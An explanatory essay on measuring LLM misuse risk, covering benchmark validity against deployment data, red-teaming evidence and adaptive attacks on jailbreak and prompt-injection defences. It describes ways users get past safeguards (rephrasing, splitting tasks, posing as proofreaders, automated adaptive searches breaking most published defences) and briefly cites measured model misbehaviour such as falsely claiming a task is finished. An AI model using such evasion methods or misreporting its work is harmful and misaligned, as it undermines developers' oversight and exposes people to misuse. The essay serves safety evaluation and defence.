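Tests of ability can support a claim about rare harm without a count of failures. If a weapon requires a particular step and the model can't help with it, no wording of the request will get that help. Anthropic says that evaluations of its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, clearly showed that they couldn't meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This reasoning holds only if testers get the model's best work, and it fails once the model can do the step. METR makes the same point about biology benchmarks, which helped rule out risk only while models scored below experts. A high score doesn't establish that the risk is large, as the laboratory trial showed.

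Controlled trials can provide evidence by measuring steps that people complete fairly often. Only nine of the 153 participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished the core tasks, but the researchers could track everyone's progress through the earlier steps. Medical researchers similarly measure blood pressure in short trials because heart attacks are too rare to count. Such measures are useful only if they predict the outcome that matters. The trial's tasks left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a large improvement would not show that a novice could make a weapon alone.

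Skilled red teaming can also give much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's example of a team that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response, at a harm rate of 0.1%. A second campaign counts as new evidence only if different people start over. A developer could measure the team's success rate on unsafe models by planting a weakness in a copy of the model's biology safeguards.

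Reported incidents, like reproducible red-team failures, are most useful for showing that something can happen. Anthropic's cases show that scientists doing high-risk research go to some trouble to use American models. A lack of reported cases would be much weaker evidence that this doesn't happen, because for years nobody published them.

When a harm may be too rare for any feasible benchmark, Kaur recommends that developers say so and name the other evidence they are relying on. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark results still predict what people can do. A trial may finish months after a model's release, which is tolerable if the company can still tighten the safeguards. The company can't tighten them on a model whose weights people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before releasing the weights.

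## Checking the benchmark against deployment data as attackers change

Once a model is in use, its developer can check how well its misuse benchmark scores predicted misuse after release. This is a test of the benchmark's criterion validity, the degree to which a test score predicts a separately measured outcome. For a driving test, that outcome might be crashes in the year after passing.

To check whether a benchmark predicts misuse, a developer has to score several models on it before release, measure misuse of each one in deployment with the same procedure, and compare the results. Models with worse scores should also have more misuse. If the score is meant to forecast the amount of misuse, the predicted rates also have to be close to the actual rates.

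Such studies usually have very few models to compare. A benchmark with no predictive value would still rank four models correctly one time in 24. Developers also tend not to release models that score badly, so nobody learns how much attackers would have misused them.

Comparing one benchmark with another is easier than comparing it with deployment data, but it doesn't test whether either benchmark predicts what happens after release. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.72 between models' results on an agent-safety benchmark and their resistance to jailbreaks, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.97. Two benchmarks can agree because they contain similar requests, even if neither resembles what happens in deployment.

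### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

By August 2025, OpenAI's models handled its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company said the set no longer gave a useful signal and that it planned to stop publishing the results. It moved to Production Benchmarks, harder sets of conversations based on actual use of its products. The conversations are in several languages, and many have several turns. A language model grades the replies.

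OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes an earlier test that used public data, taking the 200 WildChat conversations in each category that the company's moderation tool scored as most toxic. Outsiders could largely rebuild that set, but they can't rebuild the Production Benchmarks because those conversations are private. They also can't check how many of the conversations came from people attempting misuse, or whether the grader was right. OpenAI warns that scores are generally not comparable from one system card to the next, because its policies, graders and data change.

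OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates don't represent average traffic, because OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models had handled poorly. This selection can also favour new models. Suppose two versions of the publisher's chatbot each reveal an ending in 5% of conversations, and their failures are unrelated. In a test made from the old version's failures, the old version would fail every time and the new one about 5% of the time, even though they are equally good. This bias can't be the main influence on OpenAI's scores, because GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 in eight of nine categories.

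### Comparing the scores with real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared the Production Benchmark scores of four OpenAI models with how often the models gave disallowed replies in ChatGPT. An automated grader checked about 700,000 conversations for GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 for each of the other three. The categories closest to misuse are help with violent wrongdoing and help with non-violent wrongdoing.

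| Model | Violent: benchmark failures | Violent: per 100,000 replies in use | Non-violent: benchmark failures | Non-violent: per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 | 11.4% | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 | 16.3% | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 24.9 | 7.7% | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 15.9 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

For non-violent wrongdoing, the benchmark ranked the models almost correctly, with only GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 in the wrong order (rank correlation 0.8). For violent wrongdoing, the ranking was nearly backwards (−0.8), and GPT-5 had both the best benchmark score and the highest rate in deployment. With only four models, either correlation could be due to chance, and some of the differences in deployment rates are small. The rates of violent wrongdoing for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from only about 40 and 50 replies, respectively.

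Across all nine categories and three successive releases, the benchmark score and the real rate moved in the same direction 16 times out of 27. Random guessing would do at least that well about 22% of the time. Three of the misses were in extremism, where no model failed any benchmark item, although the rate in use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The benchmark also predicted the size of the rates poorly. Williams and colleagues fitted the earlier models' scores to their real rates and used the fit to forecast the rates for GPT-5.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 11.4.

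These results show that taking test items from real use isn't enough to make the score a good forecast. The Production Benchmarks can still be useful for finding weaknesses, which is what hard examples are for.

Williams and colleagues had more success with a random sample. They took recent conversations, removed everything after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. This method, deployment simulation, correctly predicted 20 of the 27 directions of change. Among the 13 rates that changed by at least half, it got 12 right and the benchmark got 7. But it predicted the size of GPT-5.4's rates across 20 categories no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2, a baseline that any benchmark meant for forecasting should have to beat.

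The real rates are also incomplete. The study left out OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the API, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Guru and colleagues report that 80% of the 832 banned accounts in Anthropic's data had misused the company's coding agent. If people misuse OpenAI's products in a similar way, the study excluded the product where most cyber misuse happens. A disallowed reply in ChatGPT also doesn't prove that someone used it to cause harm.

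### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers don't have recent ChatGPT conversations to sample. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could substitute for such conversations. WildChat's million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for letting researchers publish what they typed.

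Sheahan and Carroll drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random and regenerated the final reply with five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). GPT-5 graded the replies in 19 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as help with crime or biological risks, and eight covered misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. They measured the real rates on roughly 200,000 or more recent conversations per model.

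The public WildChat data gave rough but useful predictions. For the three newest models, they were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11, so a predicted rate of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about 1 to 110. The predictions could still separate common failures from very rare ones, because the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000. They also helped somewhat to rank the models within a category, with an average rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement.

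It did worst on six categories connected with agents and tools, including fabricated facts and false claims to have finished a task. Errors in those categories averaged about 37 times those in the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of that average, but the weakness is unsurprising because WildChat contains little work with tools, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages.

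Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 conversations with 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed closely with one from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing model behaviour, on the 11 models that both covered. They had no production data from the other companies, so they could not check whether either test predicts how those companies' models behave in use.

Outsiders can reasonably estimate how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary chats by replaying WildChat conversations. These replays are much weaker evidence about adversaries, who had good reason to avoid a service that published their messages. Those who used it anyway were writing to an older model, and a replay can't show what they would have tried next if the new model had refused.

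### A year of change among banned accounts

The data on 832 accounts gives some idea of how quickly attacks change. Guru and colleagues compared the two halves of the year ending in March 2026. Account discovery (listing the users on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malware and other tools by 12%. They don't say whether these are relative changes or percentage points.

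If the changes are relative, they would hardly affect a benchmark's weights, because a technique that made up 4% of observations would fall to about 3.5% after a 12% drop. The most common techniques stayed much the same.

The accounts' risk scores changed far more, with the share rated medium risk or higher rising from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues think attackers are increasingly using AI inside networks they have already entered, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

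The data had about 0.5 riskier accounts for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.3 in the second. For better detection to explain all of that rise, with the real mix unchanged, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow about two and a half times. That would be a large improvement for six months, but possible. The rise in techniques used inside networks doesn't settle whether the real mix changed either, because catching more of the riskier attackers would also add more of those techniques to the data.

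The next set of figures will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has used these findings to update its classifiers to catch more high-risk accounts. Running the old and new classifiers on the same month's traffic would show how much of any further rise came from the update.

### When a defence changes the attacks

Better safeguards change what attackers do as well as what the provider notices. A blocked user can rephrase the request, split the task into harmless-looking pieces or move to another model. Anthropic's cases include all three. In one, a platform automatically sent refused biology requests to another company.

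This can make a benchmark improve while misuse stays the same. Suppose 1,000 readers a month try to get an ending out of the publisher's chatbot. Of these, 700 ask plainly, and 1% of them succeed. The other 300 pose as proofreaders, and 20% of them succeed. That makes 67 successes, and a benchmark with the same mix of attacks gives an attack success rate of 6.7%.

The publisher then blocks everyone who claims to be a proofreader. Of the 300, 90 give up and 90 go to another company's chatbot. The other 120 start ruling out suspects one at a time, and half of them succeed. The chatbot still reveals 67 endings in total, but the benchmark's success rate falls to 0.7% because it contains only the two old methods. The 90 readers who went to the other chatbot don't appear in the publisher's log, whether or not they got an answer there.

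A real change in defences can be much larger than this. According to OpenAI, the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Users can retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. Attack records from before that release may not reflect what attackers have done since, even if their aims are the same.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

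An adaptive attack is one that the attacker changes in response to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried such attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

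Two of the defences add wording to the model's instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters that screen text for attacks failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

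More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition. Together they broke every scenario in a selected group, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

None of these figures predicts how often real attackers will succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the defences could be broken at all, so they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and gave their program access to each filter's confidence score, which an outsider often can't get. The competition is closer to real misuse, because people succeeded even with limited information about the target. Filters can still be worth having, since they stop some careless or unskilled attackers.

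Studies from 2026 have found the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, though its size is uncertain. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of up to 50% for adaptive attacks against defences that had done well on fixed ones. However, it tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases from a vulnerable subset, which probably exaggerates the difference.

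*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injections for each defence. These restored much of the attackers' success against most defences that had stopped fixed injections. Two exceptions, CaMeL and ROPE, track where information came from and limit what an agent may do with it. Rewording an injection doesn't get past correctly set limits. But limits can also stop an agent from doing its work, as when CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn.

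These stricter defences haven't faced enough independent attacks either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most of their headline results come from fixed benchmarks and that researchers have no standard adaptive test for these defences.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method of training agents to resist injections, reports an automated attack that made no progress against most of the models and defences tested. The paper concludes that the attack failed to learn, and claims robustness only against fixed attacks. A benchmark builder who reports an adaptive test should first show that the attack works on an undefended model.

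### Keeping a benchmark current

*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the jailbreaks generally worked less well on newer models. The newer models may be safer, or their developers may have trained them on those jailbreaks. Testing only old attacks can't distinguish these explanations, so a maintained benchmark needs several sets of items.

| Set | What it contains | What its score is for |
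|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Items kept unchanged from earlier versions | Finding regressions |
| Current attacks | Recent attacks, weighted by the attack record | Estimating how the model does against present misuse |
| Newest attacks | The latest additions, kept private and out of training | Checking whether safeguards work on unfamiliar attacks |
| Attacks not yet seen in use | Methods from red teams and capability tests | Release decisions |

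To sort items into these sets, the maintainer needs to record when each attack first appeared. Research on malware detection shows why dates matter. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined detectors for malicious Android apps, some of which had reported near-perfect scores, and found that many studies had inflated their results by mixing old and new apps. A detector could then train on apps released after the ones in its test, which is impossible in real use. A safety classifier should likewise train only on attacks from before a cut-off date and be tested only on later ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides ten months of dated prompts, both jailbreaks and harmless ones, for this kind of test.

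Retrained detectors still need later tests. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the malware study, found that detectors could perform unevenly over time even when researchers kept retraining them.

The newest attacks are useful for testing only if they stay out of the training data. OpenAI drew its prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 from the same data it had trained the model on, and said that the tests didn't measure how well the model would handle new attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a better design. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that had produced none of the training data, and a separate test used attackers that adapt over several turns. These are still OpenAI's own attackers, so a set of recent attacks by real people would add information that these tests can't provide.

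The maintainer should decide in advance what will trigger a rebuild. One sensible trigger is the number of newly recorded attacks that are uncovered, meaning they fit no category with enough test items. Suppose the publisher's benchmark normally leaves 10% of attacks uncovered, and staff check 50 new attacks each month. They would expect to find about five uncovered attacks. If they rebuild whenever they find at least ten, the chance of a false alarm in any month is about 2.5%.

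Twelve monthly checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 26%. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) warns that a statistical test designed for a single use can mislead when repeated. Raising the trigger to 12 uncovered attempts cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm to about 4%. If the uncovered share rose to 30%, the staff would still have about an 86% chance of noticing in a given month.

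A smaller change would be easier to miss. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), monitors that tracked classifiers' scores could detect the arrival of real jailbreak prompts. But when they used 200 scores at a time, they didn't reliably detect a small set of attacks that add computer-generated text to a request. The maintainer should therefore also review the benchmark after any major change to the safeguards or the product, even if the count hasn't risen.

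Adding items to a benchmark can be cheap. Wang and colleagues spent an average of $3.28 to reconstruct each agent incident, and rerunning the collection on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. Finding and checking new attacks probably takes more effort than turning them into tests.

Each stored attack should come with the conditions under which it worked. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reran jailbreaks that had succeeded against a small Llama model and changed only the date in the model's standing instructions. Up to 32% of the reproducible successes then failed. A maintainer who didn't control for the date could mistake those failures for an improvement in the model's safety.

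When a new version of the benchmark replaces an old one, the maintainer should run both on the same few models. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a change in the score came from the models or the test items. Anyone who publishes a forecast should also keep a copy of the original method and grader, so that the forecast can be checked fairly later. OpenAI published a forecast for GPT-5.5 but couldn't check it fairly because it had since changed its simulation method.

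Attacks that nobody has seen in use should stay out of the weighted success rate, since there is no evidence of how common they are. If one later turns up in the attack record, the maintainer can move it to the current set and note how long it took to appear. After a few years, these records would show whether the red team had been anticipating real attackers or mostly finding methods that nobody adopted.

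Public benchmarks rarely get this sort of upkeep. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. They interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, some of whom didn't know whether anyone was using their work. Those in industry said their safety evaluations relied on user logs, user feedback and red teaming instead of published benchmarks.
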